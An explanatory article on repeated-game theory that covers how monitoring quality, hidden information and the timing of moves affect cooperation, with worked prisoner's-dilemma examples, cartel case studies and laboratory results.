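# Information acquisition and cooperation where defection is unobservable

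## What does cooperation require, and what can a player learn?

In game theory, two players cooperate when each gives up something to benefit the other by more. Each would do even better by taking the benefit without contributing, so cooperation requires a threat of punishment, a binding contract, or a reason to expect that the other player will make the same choice as oneself. Information affects all of these. A player who sees what the other did last time can punish a defection, so knowledge of past conduct often makes cooperation easier. But a player who learns, before signing an agreement, that she will be the one to pay may refuse to sign. Players may also stop trusting someone they know to be well informed. Cooperation is harder still when nobody can see whether the others defect, because players then have little or no basis for punishment.

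### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each of two players may pay 1 so that the other receives 3. They choose at the same moment and cannot bind themselves by a promise. To pay is to cooperate, and to keep the money is to defect. A player's own payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | −1 |
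| She defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. She gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Defection therefore dominates cooperation. If both players reason this way, each gets 0, although each would have had 2 if both had cooperated.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the two players meet in every period with no known end, and let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period relative to this one. (δ can also include the chance that the relationship breaks off.) Suppose also that each player sees exactly what the other has done, and cooperates until someone defects, then defects for ever. Lasting cooperation is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), while a player who defects gets 3 now and 0 in every later period. Cooperating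 is therefore at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3.

Comparing the temptation with the punishment gives the same threshold. A player who defects saves 1 today but loses 2 in each later period. That loss is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least as large as the saving when δ ≥ 1/3. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting for good, one who went back to cooperating would lose 1 and get nothing in return. Cooperation would fail if the players knew which meeting was their last. Both would defect in that period, which would leave nothing to lose in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

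Patience makes cooperation possible but not certain. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium (a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone) at every value of δ. With enough patience, a lopsided bargain is also an equilibrium, in which one player cooperates every time and the other every second time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. Under the folk theorem, the general result, sufficiently patient players can support almost any payoffs that meet two conditions. In the terms of *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016), the payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some mixture of the players' actions yields them, and strictly individually rational, meaning that each player gets more than the minimum the others can hold her to, which is 0 in the example.

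### Seeing what the other has done

The threshold of 1/3 depends on perfect monitoring, meaning that each player sees everything the other does. Suppose the payments are sent by post and some get lost. (The 3 is then the average value of a payment, including losses.) If the post office publishes a list of deliveries that both players read, monitoring is public. The signal is noisy, but both players see the same one and can base their next moves on it. If each player sees only her own letterbox, monitoring is private. A player who finds it empty does not know whether the other defected or the post failed, and an honest sender does not know that her payment was lost. If the recipient punishes her by defecting, the sender will see no reason for it.

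Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gives secret price-cutting in a cartel as an example of private monitoring and attributes the mathematical difficulty of such games to the players' lack of common information. How much players can cooperate therefore depends on more than their patience. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, notes that the folk theorem covers the case in which the discount factor δ approaches 1 while the monitoring stays fixed, but leaves open how discounting, monitoring and the payoffs of a single round jointly determine the prospects for cooperation.

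In the extreme case, defection leaves no trace, because the probability of every signal is the same whether a player cooperates or defects. Nothing her partner observes depends on her action, so her partner's later behaviour cannot depend on it either. Defecting still saves her 1 but no longer leads to the future loss of 2δ/(1 − δ), so she defects in every period, however patient she is. Defection can be detected even when players cannot see each other's actions. In the plain version of the example, a player who receives 3 knows that the other has paid, so her own payoff is a perfect monitor. Defection stays hidden only if the benefit comes too late to act on or is mixed with so much else that she cannot tell its source.

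### Conduct, stakes and decisions

By monitoring, a player learns what the other has done in the past. She can also learn about the stakes, including her own position. For example, she might learn that paying will cost her 5 this year instead of 1, or that she is about to move away and will never need the other's help again. She can also learn what the other is going to decide, either by seeing the move before she makes her own or by predicting it well.

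Punishment depends on knowing how the other player acted. Knowing the stakes changes what a player expects to gain from an agreement, and may give her a reason to leave one she would have accepted in ignorance. Knowing the other player's decision seems useless in a single prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cares only about the effects of her act defects whatever she expects the other to do. It matters if the other's choice depends on a prediction of hers, or if she treats her own choice as evidence of what the other will do, as evidential decision theory allows.

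A player may also know more about one thing than another. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study global games, in which each player gets her own, possibly noisy, reading of an economic state that affects everyone's payoffs. They find that the player with the better reading can earn less than her rival in the only equilibrium. She has little or no uncertainty about the state but may be more uncertain about what her rival will do.

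Other players may be unable to tell that a player has learned something. This hidden learning differs from hidden defection, since a firm can secretly read a rival's order book without secretly cutting its own price, or the reverse. Hidden defection weakens punishment. The effect of hidden learning is less obvious and depends on why information would ever hurt the person who has it.

### Free information for a lone decision-maker

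In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent who decides alone never lowers her expected utility by making a free observation before she chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an independent proof by Leonard Savage in 1954.

To prove this, let f(j, k) be the utility of act j when the observation is k, multiplied by the probability of k. An agent who does not look must pick one act for all outcomes, so she can get at most maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent who looks can pick the best act for each outcome, which gives her Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). This sum is at least as large, because she can still choose the act she would have chosen without looking. It is strictly larger unless one act is best for every outcome.

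Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse that wins or loses $1. The agent thinks the horse has a one-half chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing to her. A free tip, equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, would move her estimate to 0.8 or 0.2. She bets if the tip is favourable, with an expected gain of 60 cents, and doesn't bet if it is unfavourable. Hearing the tip is therefore worth 30 cents to her in advance, even though it may mislead her.

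Good's assumptions matter as much as his conclusion:

- The observation costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunity.
- Making it does not affect any event on which the success of her acts depends.
- She maximises expected utility, and her preferences stay the same.
- She updates by conditionalisation: her new probability for a hypothesis is her old probability for it given what she has learned.
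- She is sure in advance that she will do all this.

Philosophers have attacked several of these. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, argues that the theorem can fail even for a lone agent if she holds a range of probabilities rather than the single number Good assumed. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a case more relevant to games. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, or $2 in a white box if she foresaw that the agent would not. The other box is empty. The agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely. If the agent does not look, she takes the white box and expects $1. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by her earlier estimate. This calculation uses causal decision theory, under which one should choose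 the act with the best expected effects. The weather has no bearing on the boxes, so the harm comes from what she infers from having looked.

### When others know that a player is informed

Wheeler quotes Savage's intuitive reason for the theorem: "the person is free to ignore the observation". In a game, this freedom helps a player little, because the other players act on what they expect her to do with her knowledge.

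*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses two competing manufacturers to show how information can hurt the player who receives it. In a simple numerical version, production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader produces 6, the follower's best reply is 3, and their profits are 18 and 9. The follower earns 7 less than it did without the information. It would like to declare that it will produce 4 regardless, but the leader has no reason to believe this, because once the leader has produced 6, producing 4 would only reduce the follower's profit further.

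A player can suffer in the same way from learning the stakes. Wheeler takes the following game from the economist Martin Osborne. There are two equally likely states of the world. Player 1 chooses between a cautious move, which always pays him 1, and a trusting one. Player 2 chooses between a safe action and two risky ones, one of which fits each state. With Osborne's free parameter set at 1/3, the payoffs to Player 1 and Player 2, in that order, are:

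| | Safe action | Risky action that fits the state | Risky action that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is cautious | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1 trusts | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Both players can do better when Player 2 does not know the state. If neither knows it, a risky action has an even chance of fitting the state. If Player 1 trusts her, Player 2 gets 1.5 on average from a risky action and 2 from the safe one. If he is cautious, she gets 0.5 on average from a risky action and 2/3 from the safe one. She therefore plays safe, so he can trust her, and each gets 2. If Player 2 is told the state and Player 1 knows this, the risky action that fits the state is her best choice whatever he does. That action would leave him with 0 if he trusted her, so he becomes cautious, and each gets 1.

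The harm also does not depend on one player being better informed than the other. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, retell a game in which two players guess a card's colour aloud, one after the other. If their guesses match, each gets $2; otherwise the correct player gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour from the first, and each has an expected payoff of $3. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2.

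Whether information helps or hurts players depends on the game. *I Don't Want to Know!* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples in which it benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who does not, or nobody. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, information does not harm the player who receives it, provided that the players start with the same beliefs. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan et al., 2003) describes a class of games in which information benefits every player. In these games, under the fuller information, one outcome is at least as good as any other for all players. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, because each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the games in which cooperation is a problem.

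Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, disputes the usual reading of such examples. They compare the equilibria of two different games, one in which the player is informed and one in which she is not, and the other players know which game they are in. Neyman embeds both in a single larger game of incomplete information, in which a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only her own information improves. On this view, the harm comes from the other players knowing that she has the information, not from the information itself.

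Player 2 would not benefit from being able to learn the state in secret. Suppose she can look it up for free and Player 1 cannot see whether she does. If he trusted her to stay ignorant, she could look, take the risky action that fits the state, and get 3 instead of 2. If he were cautious, looking would still raise her payoff from 2/3 to 1. So she looks, he expects her to, and each gets 1, just as if she had looked openly. To keep the 2, she must be able to prove her ignorance, for instance by submitting her choice before anyone could know the state.

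## How can cooperation last when defection shows only in noisy signals?

A defection often leaves some trace, but bad luck can leave the same trace. Economists first studied this problem in cartels, whose members cooperate by agreeing to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. Each firm would earn more by secretly undercutting the rest. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that a cartel's success depends on how well its members can detect these price cuts.

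Rivals soon learn of a discount offered to many customers. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one price cut, it has a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of 100, and is almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. A cheating firm will therefore favour a few large buyers, and its rivals have to infer the cheating from the customers they lose. But customers also leave for other reasons, so a firm that takes only slightly more business than usual arouses no suspicion. Stigler considered a market with three sellers, where a buyer has a 90 per cent chance of staying with its supplier. He estimated that a price-cutter could gain 14.8 per cent in sales from one rival before that rival inferred cheating if there were 20 buyers, but only 2.8 per cent if there were 400. He predicted that collusion would work best against governments that open sealed bids in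 public, because each firm can then see what its rivals bid.

### Price wars without a cheat

Stigler said little about what firms should do when a suspicion may be false. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked this out for firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price. The price falls when total output rises or demand is weak, and the firms cannot observe demand. They hold back output until the price drops below an agreed trigger, then produce what they would without a cartel for a fixed number of periods, and then hold back again. A firm that overproduces earns more at once but makes such a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the extra profit balances the expected loss from that added risk.

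No firm in this model ever cheats. Each can work out that the others gain nothing by cheating, so when the price falls, they all know that demand was weak. They still fight a price war, because if they forgave a low price whenever they were sure that no one had cheated, they would forgive every low price. Each firm could then overproduce without risking a price war, and would start to do so.

The threat is credible in the usual sense, because a firm that expects the others to raise output does best to raise its own. It is weaker if the firms can talk, because all of them would gain by agreeing to skip the war once. The scheme works only if they cannot make such a deal or doubt that it would remain an exception.

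Green and Porter thought that their model fitted the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Porter's estimates implied about one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks. But according to Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Glenn Ellison studied the same data in 1994 and found that the estimated threat of price wars was too weak to deter cheating. He also found signs of secret price cuts, which the model rules out.

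### The cost of false alarms

The running example shows how much cooperation can survive. Suppose that after each period both players see the same signal, good or bad, and learn nothing else about what the other did. The signal is bad with probability p if both cooperated, which is a false alarm, and with the higher probability q if one of them defected. Suppose also that the equilibrium is symmetric, so that both players always follow the same plan, and that neither randomizes.

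Let L be the present value of what each player loses when the signal is bad instead of good. Defecting saves a player 1 and raises the probability of a bad signal from p to q, so L must be at least 1/(q − p) to deter it. But the signal is also bad with probability p when all players cooperate, so each expects to lose at least p/(q − p) in every such period.

Now let V be the total value of the best symmetric equilibrium to each player. In its first period she gets 2. After a good signal she can look forward to V again, and after a bad one she loses L. With L as small as deterrence allows,

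V = 2 + δV − p/(q − p).

Moving δV to the left gives (1 − δ)V, which is the average payoff per period:

v = 2 − p/(q − p).

The players must also have enough to lose. The harshest penalty is the end of all cooperation, and each player would then lose δv/(1 − δ). This loss must be at least 1/(q − p), so δ must be at least 1/(1 + 2q − 3p).

| Bad signal if both cooperate (p) | Bad signal if one defects (q) | Likelihood ratio (q/p) | Best average payoff | Lowest discount factor |
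|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.875 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 5/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 5/3 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0 (no cooperation) | none |

In the last row the formula gives 2 − 3 = −1. Since a player can always get 0 by defecting, no cooperation is possible. The payoff depends on p and q only through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a bad signal is after a defection than after cooperation. In this example the ratio must exceed 1.5 for cooperation to be possible. If bad signals are rare but the ratio is the same, as in the fourth row, patient players can still get 5/3.

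Patience does not reduce the loss from false alarms. Take p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, so that a bad signal must reduce the value of each player's future by 10/3. At δ = 0.9 that future is worth 15, so the players can use a public lottery that ends cooperation with probability 2/9 after each bad signal. More patient players can end cooperation less often, but each ending destroys more future value, so the expected loss stays at 1/3 per period. The players could instead defect for three periods after each bad signal and then start again, for an average payoff of about 1.61 per period. Ending cooperation for good at the first bad signal would give them only 1.05.

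As q approaches p, the penalty needed to deter defection grows without limit. Cooperation fails once the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, well before q equals p. When q = p, the signals carry no information about defection, and both players get a payoff of 0.

Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin found a similar loss in 1986, in a partnership whose projects succeed or fail with a probability that depends on the partners' total effort. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that even the best equilibria in that partnership fall short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount at every discount rate, partly because there is a limit to how many times likelier any outcome is after shirking than after effort. Without such a limit, patience helps. If the noise in a price is normally distributed, a low enough price is almost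 conclusive evidence of cheating. Very patient firms can reserve a severe punishment for such prices and lose almost nothing, as long as the time between their decisions stays the same. David Pearce, in a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), makes the related point that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly usually wastes value, because the added signals separate good conduct from bad less well.

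*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on how strong players' incentives can be in repeated games in general, whether signals are public or private. The limit depends on discounting, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium. Payoff variation matters because a signal can motivate a player only if her payoff depends on it, so her payoff also changes when the signal is wrong.

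Better public signals therefore help. Cutting p from 0.3 to 0.1 while q stays at 0.4 turns a case where cooperation cannot last into one worth 5/3 to each player. Kandori proved a general version in 1992: as public monitoring becomes more accurate, the set of payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium expands. Because both players see the same signal, they can blur a precise one with a public lottery and act on the blurred version, so they can still reach every payoff they could before. The result assumes fixed timing. Information that comes faster, or that players can react to faster, may have the opposite effect.

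### Punishing only the suspect

The formula above assumes that both players suffer after a bad signal. Suppose instead that each player has her own signal, visible to both, which is bad with probability 0.1 if she cooperated and 0.4 if she defected. A player with a bad signal pays the other a fine of 10/3. Defecting still saves 1, but it raises the expected fine by 0.3 × 10/3, which is also 1. False alarms no longer lower the players' average payoffs, because each expects to pay 1/3 per period in fines and to receive 1/3, so both get the full 2. If refusing to pay would end cooperation, a player will pay the fine as long as 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10/3, or δ ≥ 5/8.

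Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed in 1994 that players do not need money for this. Their folk theorem says that if noisy public signals statistically distinguish one player's defection from another's, sufficiently patient players can support almost the same range of payoffs as under perfect monitoring. In the running example, a player suspected of defecting could compensate the other by cooperating in a later period while the other keeps her money. This is inefficient, since the suspect loses 3 and the other gains only 1. But patient players can keep a running tally in which false alarms against one cancel false alarms against the other, and they need to settle only when the balance becomes large.

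In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) apply the theorem to firms that have promised to tell each other about security breaches. Each firm would like to read the others' reports while hiding its own breaches, and nobody can fully verify what a firm discloses. Naghizadeh and Liu find that a rating system can make honest disclosure an equilibrium among patient firms even if the ratings are sometimes wrong.

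The method fails when a signal shows that someone defected but not who. Green and Porter's market price has this problem because it depends only on total output. The result of a joint project has it too. The producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, faced the same problem in the 1990s. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe how the cartel at first monitored only a target price. When the price fell, its members blamed one another and could not settle who was at fault. They then had their trade association collect each firm's sales every month, and agreed that a firm that had sold more than its share would buy from those that had sold less.

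Collusion may even be impossible without compensation. In Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, firms see each other's sales but not each other's prices, and total demand is fixed. Suppose two firms start a price war whenever either has more than 70 per cent of the market. A firm that cuts its price slightly makes its own share more likely to pass 70 per cent, but its rival's less likely to. For small cuts the two effects cancel exactly, so the threat of a price war doesn't deter them and collusion fails. If the firm with excess sales compensates the other, collusion becomes possible again.

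### When each player sees only her own signal

Private monitoring creates a further difficulty, because the players no longer know when a punishment is due. Suppose that each player privately receives a signal of the other's move that is wrong one time in ten, and that both plan to cooperate until they get a bad signal and then defect. A player who gets a bad signal in the first period knows that the other planned to cooperate, so she concludes that the signal is false. The other has probably received a good signal and expects to keep cooperating. If she defects now, she will probably be punished, whereas if she cooperates, cooperation will probably continue. A patient player therefore keeps cooperating. But if she ignores bad signals, the other can defect without being punished, so the plan fails.

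*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) sets out this argument and describes two kinds of equilibrium that avoid the problem. Both require players to randomise. In one, each player decides at random at the start whether to cooperate conditionally or defect throughout. A bad signal then gives a player real evidence that her opponent is a defector, so she has a reason to act on it.

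The other kind, called belief-free, leaves each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever she has seen, so she never needs to guess what the other has seen. In the running example with δ = 0.9, this works if each player always cooperates after a good signal and cooperates with probability 0.54 after a bad one. Cooperating lowers a player's current payoff by 1. It also raises the chance that the other gets a good signal from 0.1 to 0.9, and so raises the chance that the other cooperates next time by 0.8 × 0.46, or about 0.37. That increase is worth 0.9 × 3 × 0.37 today, or about 1, which offsets the loss. If both cooperate in the first period, each averages 1.875, the same as a single public signal with the same error rate would allow in a symmetric equilibrium.

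In this example, privacy by itself does not lower the players' payoffs. The equilibrium's weakness is that each player must punish at a precise rate, even though she gains nothing by choosing that rate over any other.

Players can avoid such fine tuning by telling each other what they have seen. In 1998, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved a folk theorem for private signals with communication, and Naghizadeh and Liu apply it to firms that have no rating agency but can report their suspicions of one another. The citric acid cartel went further and, according to Harrington and Skrzypacz, hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports, which gave all of them the same record.

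### Noisy dilemmas in the laboratory

Aoyagi and Fréchette tested the theory of public signals with pairs of subjects who played a prisoner's dilemma that ended at random, after ten rounds on average. After each round, both members of a pair saw the same number, which tended to be higher if the other had cooperated. The experimenters used five levels of noise, from none to so much that the number carried no information, and also ran a game played only once. In theory, cooperation was possible at only the three lowest noise levels.

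Subjects cooperated less when the signal was noisier, as the theory predicts. But they cooperated less than the best equilibrium allows when noise was low, and more than it allows when noise was high. Inexperience may explain some of the excess, since cooperation at high noise declined as subjects played more games. At low noise, cooperation grew with experience. When the signal carried no information, subjects cooperated even less than when they played the game only once.

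Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) added noise to the moves themselves, so a subject who chose to cooperate sometimes defected by accident, and both players saw the resulting move. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette report that a little noise raised the overall rate of cooperation, but that the experiment showed no clear effect of monitoring in general. The rates are hard to compare across noise levels because the payoffs also differed. Noise had a clearer effect on strategy. With noise, subjects were more lenient, often waiting for a second bad result before they punished, and more forgiving, returning to cooperation afterwards.

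Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette then compared all three kinds of monitoring while holding expected payoffs fixed. Their 206 subjects at New York University played games that continued after each round with probability 0.9. Cooperating cost a subject 8 points and gave the partner 30.4. In the noisy treatments subjects saw a signal that was wrong one time in ten, and either both members of the pair saw both signals or each saw only the signal about the other. The last four games of each session gave these rates:

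| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both made the same choice | 72% | 71% | 66% |

Over all rounds, the cooperation rate under private monitoring did not differ significantly from the rate under perfect or public monitoring, though theory might lead one to expect less cooperation. Noisy public signals produced significantly more cooperation than perfect monitoring. Leniency probably explains much of this. Subjects who had cooperated and then saw a bad result cooperated again 41 per cent of the time under perfect monitoring, 55 per cent with public signals and 47 per cent with private ones. If all the subjects with public signals had permanently stopped cooperating after the first bad signal, they would have kept only 37 per cent of the possible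 gain from cooperation.

Subjects did not seem to be playing the simplest belief-free equilibrium. It requires players to react more strongly to noisier signals, to make up for the times a wrong signal triggers the wrong reaction, but the subjects reacted most strongly under perfect monitoring. Matsushima and Toyama (2013), an experiment with private signals that Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette also discuss, likewise found that people responded more to accurate signals than to inaccurate ones.

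These private signals were informative, as a bad signal was nine times as likely after a defection as after cooperation. After each game, the subjects also learned everything that both players had done and seen, so they could find out how often a bad signal had been a false alarm. People outside a laboratory often cannot. Cooperation was much more fragile in an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), in which subjects from groups of 6 or 14 met a new partner every round. Each subject saw her current partner's move without error but saw nothing that happened in other pairs. In theory, the fear that one defection would spread through the whole group could have kept everyone cooperating, but the subjects could not sustain cooperation even when the group was small enough for this to work.

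## Why can faster information and quicker reactions end cooperation?

When players see each other's moves, quick reactions help them cooperate. Suppose the players in the running example pay by the week, so that a cooperator gives up 1 a week and her partner receives 3. They can change their actions only every D weeks and discount the future at 2 per cent a week, so the discount factor δ from one period to the next is exp(−0.02D). With perfect monitoring, cooperation needs δ ≥ 1/3, which holds whenever D is below about 55 weeks. Shortening the period makes defection less tempting, because the defector has less time to profit before her partner stops paying. But when signals are noisy, a shorter period also leaves each player with less evidence when she decides whether to punish.

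In 1991 Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce pointed out that "more frequent interaction" can mean a lower interest rate, a shorter time between moves, or a shorter wait before players receive their signals. A lower interest rate never hurts cooperation, because it gives players more to lose and leaves the signals unchanged. With imperfect monitoring, the other two changes can reduce cooperation or end it.

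### When silence is the warning

The effect of shorter periods depends on what kind of news arrives. Suppose first that the news is bad, such as customer complaints, and arrives at random at an average rate of 0.1 a week if both players cooperate and 0.4 a week if one defects. Over a short period of D weeks, the chance of a complaint is about p = 0.1D if both cooperate and q = 0.4D if one defects. The ratio of these chances stays at 4 as D shrinks, so the payoff formula 2 − p/(q − p) from the noisy-signal example still gives about 5/3.

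Cooperation is also valuable enough to make the punishment work. Defecting saves a player 1 a week and brings 0.3 extra complaints a week, so each complaint must reduce the player's expected payoff by 10/3 to deter it. At 2 per cent interest, cooperation is worth (5/3)/0.02, or about 83, so a public lottery that ends cooperation with probability 0.04 after each complaint is enough, however short the period.

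Longer periods would be better still. If the players moved once a week and reacted only to two or more complaints in the same week, they could get about 1.92, because such a week is 13 times as likely after a defection. Two complaints in the same hour are too rare to deter defection, even if they ended cooperation for good. Faster moves therefore lower these players' payoffs, but they can still cooperate.

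Now suppose that the news is good, such as successful sales, and arrives at a rate of 0.4 a week if both cooperate and 0.1 if one defects. The players can only punish its absence. The chance of silence over a period is exp(−0.4D) under cooperation and exp(−0.1D) after a defection, so the likelihood ratio is exp(0.3D), and the best symmetric payoff is

v = 2 − 1/(exp(0.3D) − 1).

| Weeks between moves (D) | Silence if both cooperate | Silence if one defects | Best average payoff | Lowest discount factor | Discount factor at 2% a week |
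|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 61% | 1.71 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 45% | 82% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 55% | 86% | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 67% | 90% | 0 (no cooperation) | none | 0.98 |

In the first three rows, the last column exceeds the one before it, so the players value the future enough for the punishment to work. Below about 1.35 weeks, cooperation is impossible at any interest rate. An hour without good news is almost as likely under cooperation (99.8 per cent) as after a defection (99.9 per cent), so players who punished it would soon end their cooperation even if no one had defected.

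### Holding back the reports

The players can avoid this problem and still be free to change their conduct at any moment. Suppose they receive the good news only in a report every T weeks, and risk ending cooperation only if a report is empty. With T = 5, an honest pair gets an empty report 14 per cent of the time, as in the first row of the table.

The incentive constraint is different, however. A player who could move only every five weeks had to choose between defecting for all five and not defecting at all. Now she can defect for an hour. Five weeks of defection raise the chance of an empty report by 47 percentage points, or 9.4 points for each week's saving. A very short defection raises it at a rate of only 4.1 points per week, because other good news will probably fill the report anyway. The penalty must be large enough to deter that short defection, so it rises from about 11 to about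 25. The average payoff for patient players is then

v = 2 − 10/(3T),

or 1.33 at T = 5, compared with 1.71 when their conduct is fixed for five weeks. If reports came at once, players who could move at any moment would get 0.

A penalty that deters the shortest defection also deters longer ones. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, prove this for a similar scheme, because the gain from defecting grows in proportion to its length while the added risk of punishment grows exponentially. At 2 per cent interest, with discounting within the five weeks included, the payoff is about 1.30 and the penalty about 27. Cooperation is then worth 65, so the threat of losing it is large enough to support the penalty. With reports every ten weeks, the penalty would have to exceed 180, which is more than cooperation could be worth at that rate. For long delays, it is more practical to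 punish any report with unusually little good news.

Delay works because it keeps the players from knowing how the test is going. Suppose they saw each success as it happened but still punished only when all five weeks passed without one. After a success in the first week, both would know that the report could not be empty, so they could defect safely for the remaining four weeks.

### When prices never stop moving

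Many signals are neither good nor bad news in this sense. A market price moves all the time, and a little more supply lowers it only slightly on average. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that two firms in such a market cannot collude at all under three conditions:

- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can react to it quickly.
- The public signal depends only on their total supply, not on who supplied it.

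In the model, each firm secretly chooses a rate of output and holds it for a period of length D. Both then see the average price, whose random error is normally distributed with variance σ²/D. A shorter period makes this average noisier but doesn't change how much an extra unit of output affects the expected price, so cheating becomes harder to distinguish from chance.

The running example can show how quickly cooperation disappears. Suppose both players watch one noisy index, and a defection lowers its weekly average by one standard deviation. They end cooperation whenever the index falls below a cutoff, which they set as low as deterrence allows. At 2 per cent interest a week, the best they can do is this:

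| Time between moves | How long cooperation lasts on average | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2,000 weeks | 1.95 |
| 0.1 week (17 hours) | 130 weeks | 1.46 |
| 0.03 week (5 hours) | 25 weeks | 0.67 |
| 0.02 week (3 hours 20 minutes) | no cooperation | 0 |

If the period becomes a hundredth as long, the gain from defecting once also falls to a hundredth, so the cutoff needs to add only a hundredth as much to a defector's risk. But the chance of a false alarm falls only to roughly a tenth, because it shrinks with the square root of the period's length. With a hundred times as many periods, the players face about ten times as many false alarms per week. These false alarms make cooperation less valuable, so the threat of losing it becomes weaker. The players must then make the test more sensitive, which causes still more false alarms.

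Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain the loss by comparing two short tests with one pooled test. Suppose the firms check the average price each week and start a price war if it falls below a cutoff. If they could change output only every two weeks, they could still apply both weekly tests and deter cheating about as well. But a single test of the two-week average would deter cheating equally well with fewer price wars, because a poor first week followed by an excellent second one is weak evidence of cheating and need not trigger a price war.

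If firms can move every week, an agreement to judge each other only every two weeks fails because they see the first week's price before the second begins. After a high price, a firm knows that a price war is unlikely and raises its output. After a low one, it cuts output to avoid the war. Because it can adjust later, it is more willing to overproduce in the first week. It is even more tempted to do so because it expects its rival to cut back after a low price too, and so to bear part of the cost of avoiding the war. Sannikov and Skrzypacz regard this last effect as decisive, because a firm deciding alone would only benefit from being able to adjust.

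In their numerical example, the expected price is 1 minus total output, and there are no production costs. Two competing firms produce 1/3 each and earn 1/9, or about 0.111, while each could earn 0.125 by sharing the monopoly profit. The interest rate is 10 per cent a year, and the noise in a day's average price is about as large as the monopoly price. If the firms move 100 times a year, neither can earn more than 0.113 in the best symmetric equilibrium. This is at most about 1.5 per cent above the competitive profit, whereas full collusion would add 12.5 per cent. The firms do better when they move about once a year. With much longer periods, their profits fall again because a firm can profit from cheating for longer before the other can respond.

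Collusion also fails when firms react quickly even if prices do not look chaotic. In another version of the model, prices drift towards a level set by total output, so anyone can tell from the current price whether the firms are colluding. Lasting cheating would be obvious, but each firm decides only whether to produce a little more during the next moment, and a moment's cheating barely affects the price.

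### Why fines do not solve the problem

If there is a separate signal of each player's actions, a player whose signal is bad can pay the other a fine, and no value is lost. Such fines don't work when the signal shows only total supply. Suppose that firm A pays firm B whenever the price is low. The fine discourages A from overproducing, but it gives B a reason to overproduce, since B can collect the fine by driving the price down.

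The fines cancel in the algebra too. Let g be what either firm gains by overproducing for one period, and let F be the resulting rise in the fine that A expects to pay. Let a and b be the future profits that A and B respectively expect to lose if they overproduce. Deterring A requires a + F ≥ g, and deterring B requires b − F ≥ g. Adding these gives

a + b ≥ 2g.

F has dropped out. The firms must still lose enough joint profit to deter both of them, and when periods are short, false alarms make that loss too expensive. Taking turns as the monopolist fails for the same reason. Extending the current monopolist's turn when the price is low encourages the idle firm to stay idle but also encourages the monopolist to flood the market.

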